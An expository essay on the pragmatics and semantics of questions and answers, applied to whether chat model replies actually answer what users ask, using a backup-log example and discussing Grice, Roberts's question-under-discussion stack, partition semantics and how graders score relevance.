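# Whether chat model replies answer the question under discussion

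## What does it take for a reply to answer a question?

A chat model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that replies to what a user types. Users often ask questions, and a reply can be true, fluent and on topic without answering the question. Such a reply misses what pragmatics, the study of how people use sentences in conversation, calls the question under discussion. This is the question that the participants are committed to answering at a given point in a conversation, whether or not anyone has stated it. Philosophers and linguists developed the main ideas for human speakers between the 1960s and the 1990s, but most of those ideas also apply to a person typing to a program.

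Suppose a user who looks after an office's computers asks a chat model, "Which of the two backups, A and B, completed last night?" The user knows only that both backups were due to run, and wants to rerun any that failed before the office opens. The model might reply "Only A", "B did not", "The run started on time" or "I can't see the logs", all of which we assume are true. The user can rerun B after getting the first reply, but after getting the third they still don't know which backup to rerun, even though they have learned something about last night.

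Five properties of such replies are easy to confuse: being true, being on topic, being informative, answering the question, and serving the purpose behind it. The original four replies are all true, so the table adds three more to show what truth contributes.

| Reply | True | On topic | Informative | Answers the question | Serves the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only A" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
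| "B did not" | yes | yes | yes | in part | in part |
| "The run started on time" | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| "I can't see the logs" | yes | roughly | yes | no | a little |
| "Only B" | no | yes | yes | yes, wrongly | no |
| "Each backup either completed or did not" | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| "Both ran again at six this morning and completed" | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

"Only B" is false, but it answers the question. A speaker can get a question wrong only by answering it. Checking the facts is the remedy for a wrong answer, but a reply that never addressed the question needs a different one.

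Being on topic is a looser requirement than answering the question. "The run started on time" is about last night's backups, so it is on topic by any ordinary standard, but it leaves open whether either backup completed. The reply "The server room had no power from nine last night until six this morning" mentions neither backup and shares hardly a word with the question. Yet if both parties know that the backups run overnight on machines in that room, it answers the question by implying that neither completed.

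### What a reply rules out

Counting the possible outcomes makes it easier to tell informing from answering. Last night had four: both backups completed, only A did, only B did, or neither did. Philosophers call such outcomes possible situations, or possible worlds. In *Assertion Revisited*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats the proposition that a sentence expresses as the set of possible situations in which the sentence is true. The proposition expressed by "B did not" covers two of the four outcomes, that only A completed and that neither did. On Stalnaker's picture, someone who asserts it proposes that the participants discard the other two.

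The number of situations to discard depends on the common ground, which is what the participants in a conversation jointly take for granted. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) includes in it the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that people believe they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses an example to show that two people can have the same information without it being common ground. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately that she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she addresses one message to both, her visit becomes common ground between them. Similarly, the contents of a log file that only the chat model has read are not common ground with the user until the model reports them.

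The context set is the set of situations that the common ground leaves open. Stalnaker calls them the "live options", as quoted in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, a teaching handout by the philosopher Ted Sider. In a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Betty and Barney agree that it will not rain today but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. Their context set therefore includes only dry days, some warm and some cold. Betty reads the forecast and tells Barney that it will be warm enough. If he accepts this, their context set no longer includes the cold days.

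We can say what is common ground between a user and a chat model, going by what the conversation has established, without first deciding whether the model has beliefs. This is because Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from shared belief but allows the common ground to include temporary assumptions, and even pretences that everyone recognises. The encyclopedia entry objects that a bare set of situations cannot explain what makes information common instead of merely shared. That is a real gap in the theory, but it matters little here, because the set is used only to track what a reply leaves open.

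The same reply can answer more or less of a question depending on the common ground. In the backup example, the user assumes nothing about which backups completed, so "B did not" leaves two outcomes open. If the user and the model had already agreed that at least one backup completed, the same reply would leave only one outcome and fully answer the question.

The context set gives "informative" a fairly exact meaning. A reply is informative if it removes at least one situation that was still open. One of the principles in Sider's handout is that an assertion should be true in some of the open situations but not all of them. "Each backup either completed or did not" repeats the question's words but is true in all the open situations, so it removes none. "The run started on time" would also remove none if the user had just mentioned that it did.

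The reply is informative to the user in the example, who did not know whether the run had started on time. Each of the four outcomes (both backups completed, only A did, only B did, or neither did) could follow an on-time or a late start, which makes eight possibilities. The reply rules out the four with a late start. This halves the possibilities, but all four outcomes remain, so the user is no closer to knowing which backup completed. Similarly, "I can't see the logs" rules out the possibilities in which the model can read the logs, which is useful if the user had assumed it could, but it leaves all four outcomes open.

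To answer an open question, a reply must do more than be informative. It must rule out at least one of the outcomes the question distinguishes. "Only A" rules out every outcome but one, and "B did not" rules out half of them. Formal theories use this difference to define complete and partial answers.

### What the asker wants it for

In *Introduction to Pragmatics*, the linguist Craige Roberts (2015) distinguishes people's goals within a conversation, which are questions to resolve, from their domain goals, which are things they want to achieve in the world. Resolving the user's question about backups is a conversational goal, and rerunning a failed backup is a domain goal. Roberts holds that the questions people take up should serve their existing domain goals. That is probably why answering and helping are so easy to confuse, since a speaker who does one usually does the other.

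A reply can help the user without answering the question. "Both ran again at six this morning and completed" leaves open what happened last night, but it means the user has nothing left to rerun. A reply can also answer the question in full without helping the user reach their goal. Suppose the user wants to restore a lost spreadsheet that only B would have contained. "Only A" answers the question but doesn't help recover the spreadsheet. A more helpful model might add that B holds an older copy from the night before, but "Only A" would still be an answer without that addition.

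Researchers who label conversations have to decide whether to judge a reply against the question the user typed or the larger question the user is trying to answer. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT while working on quiz questions, explicitly counts a reply as relevant if it answers what the student typed, even if it leaves the quiz question unanswered. For example, if a student asks what a term means, a reply that gives its meaning is relevant. This rule is sensible for studying how students use ChatGPT, but it would be a poor way to find out whether ChatGPT helped them with the quiz.

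### "Be relevant"

The idea behind the formal theories began as an older, informal one. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) described talk as a cooperative activity in which each contribution should suit the purpose of the exchange at that stage. He sorted the resulting expectations under four headings. Quality covers truth and adequate evidence, quantity covers giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more, and manner covers clarity and order. The fourth heading, relation, has a single maxim, "Be relevant."

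He illustrated this with baking. If someone is mixing ingredients for a cake, a helper should not hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth may be needed a little later. "The run started on time" is like the oven cloth, because it would be a good reply to a different question, such as whether the scheduler had worked.

Grice thought his maxim "Be relevant" left much unexplained, including what kinds of relevance there are, how they shift as a conversation goes on, and how people can legitimately change the subject. He called such questions "exceedingly difficult". Roberts later made the maxim more specific by proposing that a relevant utterance must address the question under discussion. On this view, "The run started on time" is not relevant because it shares information without addressing that question.

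The maxim also affects what people infer from a reply, because they assume that the speaker is following it. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver may conclude that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage is open and has petrol, since the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. A user who reads "The run started on time" may likewise conclude that the backups went well. The reply does not state this, and would still be true if both had failed.

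"B did not" also invites inferences, and they conflict. In an example from Grice, someone is asked where a friend lives and replies "Somewhere in the South of France". The hearer infers that the speaker does not know the town, since a cooperative speaker who knew it would have named it. By that reasoning, the user should infer that the model does not know whether A completed. But a user who expected one of the two backups to have worked could just as naturally infer that A completed.

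Grice also allowed for speakers who openly decline to take part, as in "my lips are sealed", and for speakers who cannot give enough information without going beyond their evidence. "I can't see the logs" is closest to the second case. It openly leaves the question unanswered, which is sometimes the best reply available. If a model could not see the logs, had no other source and still said "Only A", it would have answered the question, correctly but by luck, and broken Grice's rule against saying what one lacks evidence for.

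### What graders check

A chat model learns to reply in two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large collection of text, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. In post-training, the model produces replies, graders judge them, and developers use the judgements as rewards to make replies like the well-rated ones more likely. A grader can be a person, a program or another model. Developers often train a reward model on these judgements so that it can score far more replies than people could read. In constitutional AI, according to the data-education company TDWI (2026), a separate model judges which of two replies to the same prompt better fits a written set of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) adds that Claude itself ranks possible responses, and that the company can use these rankings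 to train later versions.

Rewards can favour only what the graders notice. A grader that checks each statement against the logs will pass both "Only A", which answers the question, and "The run started on time", which does not, so training on its scores will not favour the answer. A grader that checks for topic will pass both of these replies and also "Only B".

Relevancy scores were a poor guide to correctness in a test of chat models on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 737 questions requiring written answers to 15 models without internet access. Grading models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for relevancy, meaning how directly it addressed the question, and separately for correctness against an expert's reference answer. Average relevancy ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, but no model averaged more than 0.45 on correctness.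 Amazon's Nova Lite had the second-highest relevancy and the lowest correctness. Across the models, the two scores tended to move in opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.46.

The correctness score depends mainly on factual agreement with the expert's answer, so an answer also loses marks for what it leaves out. The low scores therefore do not mean that more than half of what the models wrote was false. Penalizing omissions makes the score useful for judging whether a reply answers the question. Compared with a reference answer of "Only A", "The run started on time" would score poorly, although it is true. A reference answer thus lets a grader check both whether a reply is true and whether it answers the question, but somebody has to write the reference answer first. The relevancy score is harder to interpret, because Manrique and colleagues describe it both as directness in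 addressing the question and as "on-topicness", and the backup example shows that a reply can be on topic without addressing the question directly.

Some tests of relevance include only easy cases. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tests small language models on pairs of replies, one of which breaks a maxim. For the maxim of relation, the bad reply to "What songs do you know?" is "I know how to tie my shoes", and the bad reply to a question about a favourite animal is about pencils. Each bad reply changes the subject, so a model could pick the good one by topic alone. Success on these items would not show that the model can distinguish between replies on the same topic, such as "Only A" and "The run started on time".

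Other graders are told to look for an answer. *MemTrapBench* (2026), a test of how chat models use stored memories, grades relevance separately from factual correctness. The lowest point on its relevance scale describes replies full of irrelevant content in which the actual answer is "buried, absent, or impossible to extract cleanly". This comes closer to what the user with the backups needs, although it gives the same score to a reply with no answer and a reply with a buried answer that the user could find by reading on.

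A grader may apply even the right instruction badly. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) had a model judge replies to questions from the discussion site Reddit by Grice's four maxims. They defined relation as addressing the original post without changing the topic. Two people checked 150 of the model's judgements on each maxim. They accepted 51% and 73% of the judgements on relation, the lowest figures of the four, compared with 94% and 92% on quality, which here meant seeming genuine and reliable. The grading model, Llama-3.1-8B, was small and already old, so stronger graders may well do better. But the two people agreed with each other less about relation than about any other maxim, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the instruction rather than the model.

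## Which replies count as complete or partial answers?

Semantics, the study of literal meaning, has definitions of an answer that are exact enough to use for counting answers. They all describe a question in terms of what would answer it, but they differ over what an answer is, which affects how replies such as "B did not" are classified.

### From lists of answers to cells

The logician Richard Montague built a formal grammar for part of English in which each sentence stands for a proposition, but it covered only statements. Hamblin (1973) extended it to questions in *Questions in Montague English*. He let a question stand for a set of propositions, and wrote that it "sets up a choice-situation" between them. "Who walks?" stands for the propositions that Mary walks, that John walks, and so on for everyone. For a yes/no question, the set contains a proposition and its negation. An answer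 is a statement that expresses one of the propositions in the set.

On this account, "Which of the two backups completed last night?" stands for a set of two propositions, that A completed and that B completed. "A completed" is an answer because it is in the set. Strictly, "Only A" is not an answer, because it adds that B did not complete. "B did not" is not an answer either, because it denies one of the propositions in the set.

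The linguist Lauri Karttunen (1977) kept only the true propositions, so if only A completed, the question stands for the single proposition that A completed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Karttunen acknowledged that this difference from Hamblin was inessential, since either version lets us recover the full set of possible answers. The entry's main objection to both theories is that neither has a clear criterion for a possible answer. If someone asks who is coming for dinner, it is hard to say why "Paul is coming" counts as a possible answer and "Only Paul and Nina are coming" does not.

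Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, started from the situations instead. They group two situations together if the question has the same true, complete answer in both. The groups do not overlap and together cover every situation, so they form a partition. Each group, or cell, corresponds to one complete answer.

The backup example has eight situations once we include whether the run started on time. Numbering them makes it easy to see which ones each reply rules out.

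| | Run started on time | Run started late |
|---|---|---|
| Both completed | 1 | 2 |
| Only A completed | 3 | 4 |
| Only B completed | 5 | 6 |
| Neither completed | 7 | 8 |

The user asked which backups completed, so each row is a cell. The question divides the situations into four cells of two each, regardless of start time.

| Reply | Situations left | Cells left | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
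| "Only A" | 3, 4 | 1 | complete |
| "B did not" | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 2 | partial |
| "At least one completed" | 1 to 6 | 3 | partial |
| "Only A, and the run started on time" | 3 | 1 | complete, with something extra |
| "The run started on time" | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | none |

A partial answer removes at least one cell, and a complete answer removes all but one, so every complete answer is also partial. "B did not" and "The run started on time" each remove four situations, but only "B did not" removes whole rows, so only it is a partial answer.

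*Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) uses an example with the same structure. If Alice and Grace are the only people Mary could have invited, "Who did Mary invite?" has four complete answers: both of them, only Alice, only Grace, and nobody. "Mary didn't invite Grace" is a partial answer, like "B did not". The partition includes "nobody", although Hamblin's set of propositions does not.

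### Saying more than the question needs

"Only A, and the run started on time" is an over-answer. In the lecture slides *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, the linguist Potts (2007) defines an over-answer as an answer that picks out only part of a single cell. This reply picks out situation 3 and discards situation 4, although the user didn't need to tell them apart.

Potts also presents a way of ranking replies. One reply is better than another if it leaves open only some of the cells that the other leaves open. If two replies leave the same cells open, the one that adds less is better. "Only A" therefore ranks above the longer version, whose second half is a filler claim, meaning a true statement that does not help answer the question.

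The ranking is too strict if we apply it only to the words of the question. One of Potts's examples is "Is Ali in room 443?", answered with "No, she's in room 434". A plain "No" would be a complete answer, but most people would expect the room number too. Potts suggests this is because the reply addresses a larger question, which is what room Ali is in. The room number completes the answer to that question, so it is not filler.

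### When one question contains another

One question entails another if every complete answer to the first also completely answers the second. "Which of the two backups completed?" entails "Did A complete?" The second question has two cells, one containing situations 1 to 4, in which A completed, and the other containing situations 5 to 8, in which it did not. Each row of the table lies wholly inside one of these cells, so anyone who knows the right row also knows whether A completed. The second question does not entail the first, because learning that A completed still leaves two rows possible.

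Groenendijk and Stokhof show that one can build larger questions by crossing yes/no questions. Crossing "Did A complete?" with "Did B complete?" gives the four rows. Crossing these with "Did the run start on time?" gives eight cells, each containing one situation. The question about the start time neither entails the user's question nor follows from it, so even a complete answer to it is not a partial answer to the user's question.

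Roberts notes that the definition works only for complete answers. For example, "B did not" partially answers "Which backups completed?" but leaves open whether A completed. Entailment can also depend on the common ground. If the user and the model both know that the two backups share a disk and always succeed or fail together, a complete answer to "Did A complete?" is also a complete answer to "Which backups completed?"

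Two questions can entail each other and still need different words for the same answer. "Which backups completed?" and "Which backups failed?" divide the situations into the same four cells, but the reply "A" means opposite things after each. Aloni and van Rooy make this point in *The dynamics of questions and focus* with "Who smokes?" and "Who doesn't smoke?", each followed by "John". They therefore track the property the question is about, smoking or not smoking, as well as the partition. We have to work out what a reply means before we can use the partition to see how much it settles.

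### Two tests for a partial answer

Roberts describes partial answers in two ways that do not always agree. Her formal definition uses a settling test, which requires a partial answer to establish, given the common ground, whether at least one proposition in the question's set is true. For the backups, it must settle whether A completed, whether B completed, or both. When she explains the example about Mary's guests, she instead uses a cell test, which requires a partial answer to rule out at least one cell.

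The reply "At least one completed" passes the cell test because it removes the bottom row, but it fails the settling test because it leaves open whether A completed and whether B completed.

Such cases are common. There are 14 ways to remove some but not all of the four cells:

- Four leave a single cell, and so settle both backups.
- Six leave two cells. Four of these settle one backup, as "B did not" does. The other two, "Exactly one completed" and "Either both completed or neither did", settle neither.
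- Four leave three cells, and none of these settles either backup.

The settling test therefore accepts eight of the 14, and the cell test accepts all 14. The cell test seems better. "Exactly one completed" narrows four cells to two, just as "B did not" does, and it would be odd to call only one of these a partial answer. The other replies can be useful too. A user who learns that at least one backup failed knows there is something to rerun, even before finding out which. Groenendijk and Stokhof also count replies of this kind as partial answers. One of their examples has the form "If A completed, so did B", which removes only the second row.

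Later authors have taken up both versions. Grindrod and Borg (2019), in *Questions Under Discussion and the Semantics/Pragmatics Divide*, restate the settling test. In their example, either one of three people is driving or nobody is. "Abe is not driving" partially answers "Who is driving?" and completely answers "Is Abe driving?" But "Somebody is driving" would fail their test, although it rules out the possibility that nobody is. For yes/no questions, the choice of test makes no difference, because settling the only proposition at issue removes one of the two cells.

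### "If it rains"

Yes/no questions cause a different problem, because Roberts counts an assertion as relevant only if it at least partially answers the question under discussion. Agha and Warstadt (2020), in *Non-resolving responses to polar questions*, point out that a yes/no question has only two cells, so a reply that removes one leaves only the other. Every partial answer is therefore complete, and every relevant reply must settle the question. Yet "If it rains" is a natural reply to "Should we cancel the picnic?", and it leaves open what to do on a dry day.

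Agha and Warstadt use short replies to argue against one possible defense of the account, that the reply has moved the conversation to another question. Suppose someone asks, "Which mathematics professor left the party at midnight?" The reply "Jill did, but she's not a mathematics professor" is acceptable, but "Jill, but she's not a mathematics professor" sounds wrong. This suggests that a short reply has to fit the question asked, while a full clause can shift to another. "If it rains" is a short reply, so it should be a response to the question about the picnic.

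Their repair is to widen the definition of relevance to include what they call reductive answers. A reply is reductive if either the reply or its negation is a partial answer. To see how this works, take four situations: it rains or stays dry, and we cancel or go ahead. "We'll cancel if it rains" removes only the situation in which it rains and we go ahead. Both cells survive, so the reply is not a partial answer. But if the reply were false, we would be in exactly that situation, and the answer to "Will we cancel?" would be no. (This takes "if" in its simplest logical sense. An appendix extends the treatment to a more elaborate theory of conditionals.)

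Two more of their examples pass in the same way:

- **"Is John going to Coachella?" "He's either going to Coachella or Lollapalooza."** The reply is false only if John is going to neither festival, and then he is not going to Coachella.
- **"Did Lucy come in first?" "She didn't come in last."** The reply is false only if Lucy came last, and in a race with several runners that means she did not come first.

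The definition still excludes replies on unrelated matters. "Mary is going to Sinn und Bedeutung" (a linguistics conference) does not help answer the question about John, whether the reply is true or false. "The run started on time" is excluded for the same reason.

On its own, the repair allows too many replies, as Agha and Warstadt recognise. For example, "Or there is life on Mars" passes the test as a reply to "Did Jane go to Lollapalooza?" because it is false only if Jane did not go and Mars is lifeless. They therefore add a rule that an assertion must exactly match one or more cells of some question already open in the conversation, either the current one or a larger one behind it. "Coachella or Lollapalooza" satisfies the rule if the larger question is where John is going, but not if the asker has heard of a planned attack at Coachella and only wants to know whether John will be safe.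 The rule is plausible, but it means we can't judge the reply without knowing what larger question the asker has in mind.

The definition also seems to leave out some good replies. Suppose the answer to "Will we cancel?" is "If it rains, but not otherwise". This rules out two situations, going ahead in the rain and cancelling on a dry day, which lie in different cells. The reply leaves both cells open, and so does its negation, so it is not reductive. Yet it is more helpful than "If it rains", because a weather forecast would now answer the question whether it predicts rain or not. Agha and Warstadt could respond that the reply makes two assertions, each of them reductive. That would account for this example, but relevance would then depend on how we divide a reply into assertions.

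Groenendijk and Stokhof had already called it "unsatisfactory" in 1984 that their theory allowed only complete answers to yes/no questions. They suggested that "if" replies are indirect answers, which make the original question depend on another one that may be easier to answer. If a chat model replies to "Did B complete?" with "Yes, if the disk had enough space", the user can check the disk. Their suggestion explains what the asker gains from the reply. It also covers "If it rains, but not otherwise", which makes the original question equivalent to the question of whether it rains. But to exclude irrelevant replies, they needed a further condition about what the asker believes other people know, and they worked it out only informally.

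Another approach, which Agha and Warstadt attribute to Büring (2003) and Hyska (2015), counts a reply as relevant if it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers in a suitable way. If the four picnic situations are equally likely, "If it rains" raises the probability of cancelling from one half to two thirds. But "If it rains, but not otherwise" leaves it at one half, so a simple version of this approach wouldn't count that reply as relevant either. It might count "The run started on time" as relevant, though, if runs that start on time are less likely to fail. Agha and Warstadt find the approach appealing and say the two kinds of theory still need a proper comparison.

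### When one example is enough

Suppose the user asks, "Which backup can I restore from?", and any completed backup will do. If both backups completed, the reply "A" gives the user everything they need. But it leaves two rows of the table open, the one where both completed and the one where only A did, so it would be only a partial answer under the partition we used before.

In *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, Ciardelli (2017) proves that a partition can represent a question only if the question has exactly one true, complete answer in every situation. "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" fails this condition when two shops sell the newspaper, because naming either one is a complete answer. "What is Alice's phone number, or what is her email address?" also fails it, because the asker will be content with either.

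Inquisitive semantics, which Ciardelli developed with Jeroen Groenendijk and Floris Roelofsen, drops the requirement. It defines the meaning of a question as the information that would resolve it. The restore question is resolved once A completed in every situation still open, or B completed in every situation still open. These conditions overlap where both completed, and the theory allows this. For questions that do form a partition, such as the original one about the backups, the theory gives the same results as before.

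Recording which pairs of situations the asker needs to tell apart is not enough, because we sometimes have to consider more than two situations at a time. Suppose there are three backups, A, B and C, and everyone knows that exactly one failed. If the user learns that the failure was in B or C, they can restore from A. Whichever two situations remain open, some backup is safe in both, but with all three open, no backup is certain to be safe. The encyclopedia entry uses a case with this structure to make the same point.

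The theory also counts an over-answer as resolving the question, because adding information to a reply that already resolves it cannot undo the resolution. "A, and the run started on time" therefore still resolves the restore question. One question entails another if whatever resolves the first also resolves the second. If at least one backup completed, finding out exactly which ones did also resolves the restore question. The reply "At least one completed" doesn't resolve it, because it gives the user no particular backup to use.

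Asking which backup to restore from presupposes that there is one, which the reply "Neither completed" denies. The encyclopedia entry calls such a reply a corrective answer and notes that most theorists do not count it as a direct answer. The user still needs to hear it, so a grader should not penalise a chat model for failing to name a backup that does not exist.

The wording of a question often does not show whether one example is enough. A traveller who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper wants one convenient shop, while a distributor checking on sales may want them all. Potts describes how to recover the question from the asker's decision by grouping situations according to which action would be best. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, this gives two groups, rain and no rain. In the original backup example, each row requires a different rerun, so the user needs to know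 the exact row. For the restore question, A and B are equally good if both completed, so one name is enough.

### Answers that rely on background knowledge

The reply about the power cut in the server room answered the user's question only because both parties knew when and where the backups run. Shared knowledge can also produce a partial answer. In an example from Agha and Warstadt, someone asks "Who ate the cookies?" and gets the reply "Jane ate the cake". If everyone knows that Jane eats only one dessert, the reply rules out Jane. Roberts includes shared knowledge in her definitions by asking what a reply implies together with the common ground.

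Groenendijk and Stokhof measure replies against the asker's information instead. "Only the older one completed" tells the user which backup completed if they know which is older. Otherwise, "Only A" and "Only B" both remain possible. The two standards can give different results when the user knows something that the model does not. If only the user knows that the backups always succeed or fail together, "B did not" tells them that neither completed, although it looks like a partial answer.

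The asker's information may also be wrong, and Groenendijk and Stokhof show that a true statement can then lead the asker to a false answer. Suppose A is on the new disk, but the user thinks B is. The model truthfully replies, "Only the backup on the new disk completed." The user concludes that B completed and A failed, and reruns A instead of B. "Only A" would have avoided the mistake, because it does not depend on what the user believes about the disks.

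## Which question is a conversation asking?

The definitions of complete and partial answers only help once we know what the question is. In the backup example we do, because the user typed it. But users also type "B failed again", which is not a question, or "And B?", which is only part of one. A full question can also be part of a larger one, and whether a reply is relevant can depend on the larger question, as it did for the reply about the two music festivals. The best-known account of which question is open at each point in a conversation is Roberts's, circulated in 1996 and published in 2012.

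### Conversation as joint inquiry

Roberts compares conversation to a cooperative game in which the players try to find out how things are and share what they find. Each thing they agree on shrinks the context set, and the game would end if only the actual situation were left. The players are therefore always working on what Roberts calls the Big Question, "What is the way things are?" Since nobody can finish answering that, they take up smaller questions, usually ones that bear on their domain goals, as when people whose backups have failed ask about backups.

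The game has two main kinds of move, questions and assertions. A question, or setup move, puts forward some alternatives, and if the other participants accept it, they all take on the goal of finding out which alternatives are true. An assertion, or payoff move, brings them closer to that goal by ruling some alternatives out. Participants can refuse a question, much as they can refuse a request. Once they accept it, they stay committed to it until they answer it or find that they can't.

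Roberts treats a move as a meaning, not a sentence, so participants can take up a question that nobody has put into words. They can also split a difficult question into easier ones, a plan Roberts calls a strategy of inquiry.

### The stack of open questions

Roberts keeps track of the open questions with a stack, a list in which the newest item sits on top. It has three main rules:

- When the participants accept a question, it goes on top of the stack. The question on top is the immediate question under discussion.
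- A question comes off when the common ground implies a complete answer to it, or when the participants find that they have no practical way to answer it.
- A new question has to help with the ones already there. Given the common ground, a complete answer to it must at least partially answer every question below it.

Roberts illustrates the rules with a deliberately laborious conversation about two people, Hilary and Robin, and two foods, bagels and tofu. Each person may or may not have eaten each food, so "Who ate what?" has 16 complete answers. The answer to every yes/no question in the example is yes.

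| Move | Open questions afterwards, bottom of the stack first | Complete answers to "Who ate what?" still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Who ate what?" | Who ate what? | 16 |
| 2. "What did Hilary eat?" | Who ate what? / What did Hilary eat? | 16 |
| 3. "Did Hilary eat bagels?" | Who ate what? / What did Hilary eat? / Did Hilary eat bagels? | 16 |
| 4. "Yes" | Who ate what? / What did Hilary eat? | 8 |
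| 5. "Did Hilary eat tofu?" | Who ate what? / What did Hilary eat? / Did Hilary eat tofu? | 8 |
| 6. "Yes" | Who ate what? | 4 |
| 7. "What did Robin eat?" | Who ate what? / What did Robin eat? | 4 |
| 8. "Did Robin eat bagels?" | Who ate what? / What did Robin eat? / Did Robin eat bagels? | 4 |
| 9. "Yes" | Who ate what? / What did Robin eat? | 2 |
| 10. "Did Robin eat tofu?" | Who ate what? / What did Robin eat? / Did Robin eat tofu? | 2 |
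| 11. "Yes" | none | 1 |

Only the answers reduce the number of possibilities. The "yes" at move 6 removes two questions from the stack, because anyone who knows whether Hilary ate each of the two foods knows what she ate. The last "yes" removes three questions.

Real strategies are less orderly, since some questions are never spoken or never answered. In another of Roberts's examples, someone asks what kinds of seafood John will eat, and the reply is "Isn't John allergic to clams?" If he is, he won't eat clams, which partially answers the first question. If he isn't, he might still avoid them for some other reason, so a "no" doesn't seem to answer even part of the first question, and the third rule seems to fail. Roberts solves this by assuming an unspoken question in between, about what reasons John would have for not eating clams. A "no" does partially answer that question. If somebody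 then mentions that John keeps kosher, the participants can drop the allergy question without answering it, because they only took it up to help answer the larger one.

### Relevance

Roberts uses the stack to define Relevance, which she capitalises to mark the technical sense. An assertion is Relevant if it at least partly answers the question on top of the stack, and a question is Relevant if it is part of a strategy for answering that top question. Her later work includes a third kind of move, the suggestion, which proposes something for the hearer to do. In a 2015 lecture, she counts a suggestion as Relevant if following it might help to settle the question.

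A reply can therefore be Relevant without being an answer. If a chat model does not have the logs, it can ask the user where they are or suggest opening them. Neither reply gives any information about which backups completed, but both are steps towards finding out.

Whether a reply is Relevant depends heavily on the common ground. In Roberts's example, someone asks whether Mary brushed her teeth this morning and hears that the only person Mary had to dinner was Lyn. This reply would normally be strange, but both speakers know that Lyn is Mary's dentist, that she nags Mary about her teeth whenever the two are alone, and that the nagging works, so the reply implies that Mary did brush them.

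Roberts has gradually come to accept that the definition is too strict. In a 2010 paper, the linguist Mandy Simons, Roberts and colleagues pointed out that "It's cloudy" is a relevant reply to "Is it going to rain?", although it leaves both answers possible. Roberts discussed this example in *Information Structure* (2012), an afterword to the original paper, but she was reluctant to weaken the definition because so much else in the theory depends on it. By 2015 she had written that the "strict, elegant formulation" needed modification to include replies that are merely likely to imply a partial answer.

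The afterword also suggests a broader notion, under which a move is Relevant if it promotes any goal the participants have accepted. A nurse tells a patient not to eat on the morning of a test, and the patient asks, "May I drink water?" The patient's question is Relevant because it helps with the goal the nurse set, even though no question was open. The reply "Both ran again at six this morning and completed" is likewise Relevant to the user who wants to rerun failed backups, although it leaves out what happened last night. That seems right, as long as we don't call the reply an answer.

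### Finding a question that nobody has asked

Stress is one clue to an unspoken question. In speech, "Mary invited NOBODY" is a natural answer to "Who did Mary invite?", but "MARY invited nobody" is not. Roberts explains the difference by replacing the stressed part with its alternatives. This turns the first sentence into a set of propositions about whom Mary invited, which matches the question, and the second into a set about who invited nobody, which doesn't. A listener can also work backward from the stress to the question. In a conversation about backups, "B failed last NIGHT" suggests that the question was when B failed, while stressing "B" instead suggests that it was which backup failed.

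Typed messages lose most of this information. A user can write "It was B that failed" or use capitals to get a similar effect, but most don't, so a chat model has to rely more on other clues. The most obvious are earlier turns. If a user has just asked "Did A complete?", "And B?" can only sensibly mean "Did B complete?", but after "Which disk is A on?" it means "Which disk is B on?"

Domain goals can also show whether the user needs to know about both backups or only one that worked. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash presumably wants the car to get there. Goals also affect how far to trust a reply. Roberts imagines a hostile witness who is asked whether the accused took money from his firm and replies, "He regularly wrote checks to cover his expenses." A prosecutor who knows the witness wants to reveal as little as possible should not assume the reply is the whole answer.

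Listeners can also infer a question that a remark presupposes, and then behave as if that question had been open all along. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. In Roberts's example, someone asks, "When are you going to China?" and hears, "Well, I'm going to China in April", with stress on both "China" and "April" and a rise in pitch after "China". The intonation presupposes a larger question, about when the traveller is going to which places, and so suggests more than one trip. The first speaker is likely to accept the larger question without comment and ask, "Where else are you going?"

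The same thing can happen in typed text. If a user asks "Did A complete?" and a chat model replies "A did, yes", the user may well wonder about B, because the reply answers the question but also suggests a larger one.

### Four other accounts

Roberts took the terms "setup move" and "payoff move" from Lauri Carlson's 1983 book *Dialogue Games*. Carlson had already argued that question-and-answer pairs organise dialogue, and that many of the questions are unspoken. But he treated unspoken questions as sentences belonging to the text, and he thought the aim of a question was for the asker to learn something. For Roberts, the aim is to add the answer to the common ground.

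The difference matters when the asker already knows the answer. Suppose the user has read the logs, knows that only A completed, and asks anyway to see whether the model can work it out. "Only A" tells the user nothing new, so it doesn't achieve the purpose of a question by Carlson's standard, but it does by Roberts's, because the answer was not yet common ground. Roberts's standard is better for our purposes because people who write test questions for chat models usually know the answers.

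Jan van Kuppevelt, another linguist, developed a looser account in the 1990s, in which what a speaker has just said can raise a new question whether or not it helps answer an earlier one. Riester adopts this idea in *Constructing QUD trees* and gives an example. Someone describes Max's lovely evening, mentions that he had a great meal, and adds that a famous chef cooked it and that it was rather expensive. The last two details answer a question about the meal, but they do not help answer what Max did that evening. Roberts's third rule would therefore exclude the question about the meal, even though people talk like this all the time.

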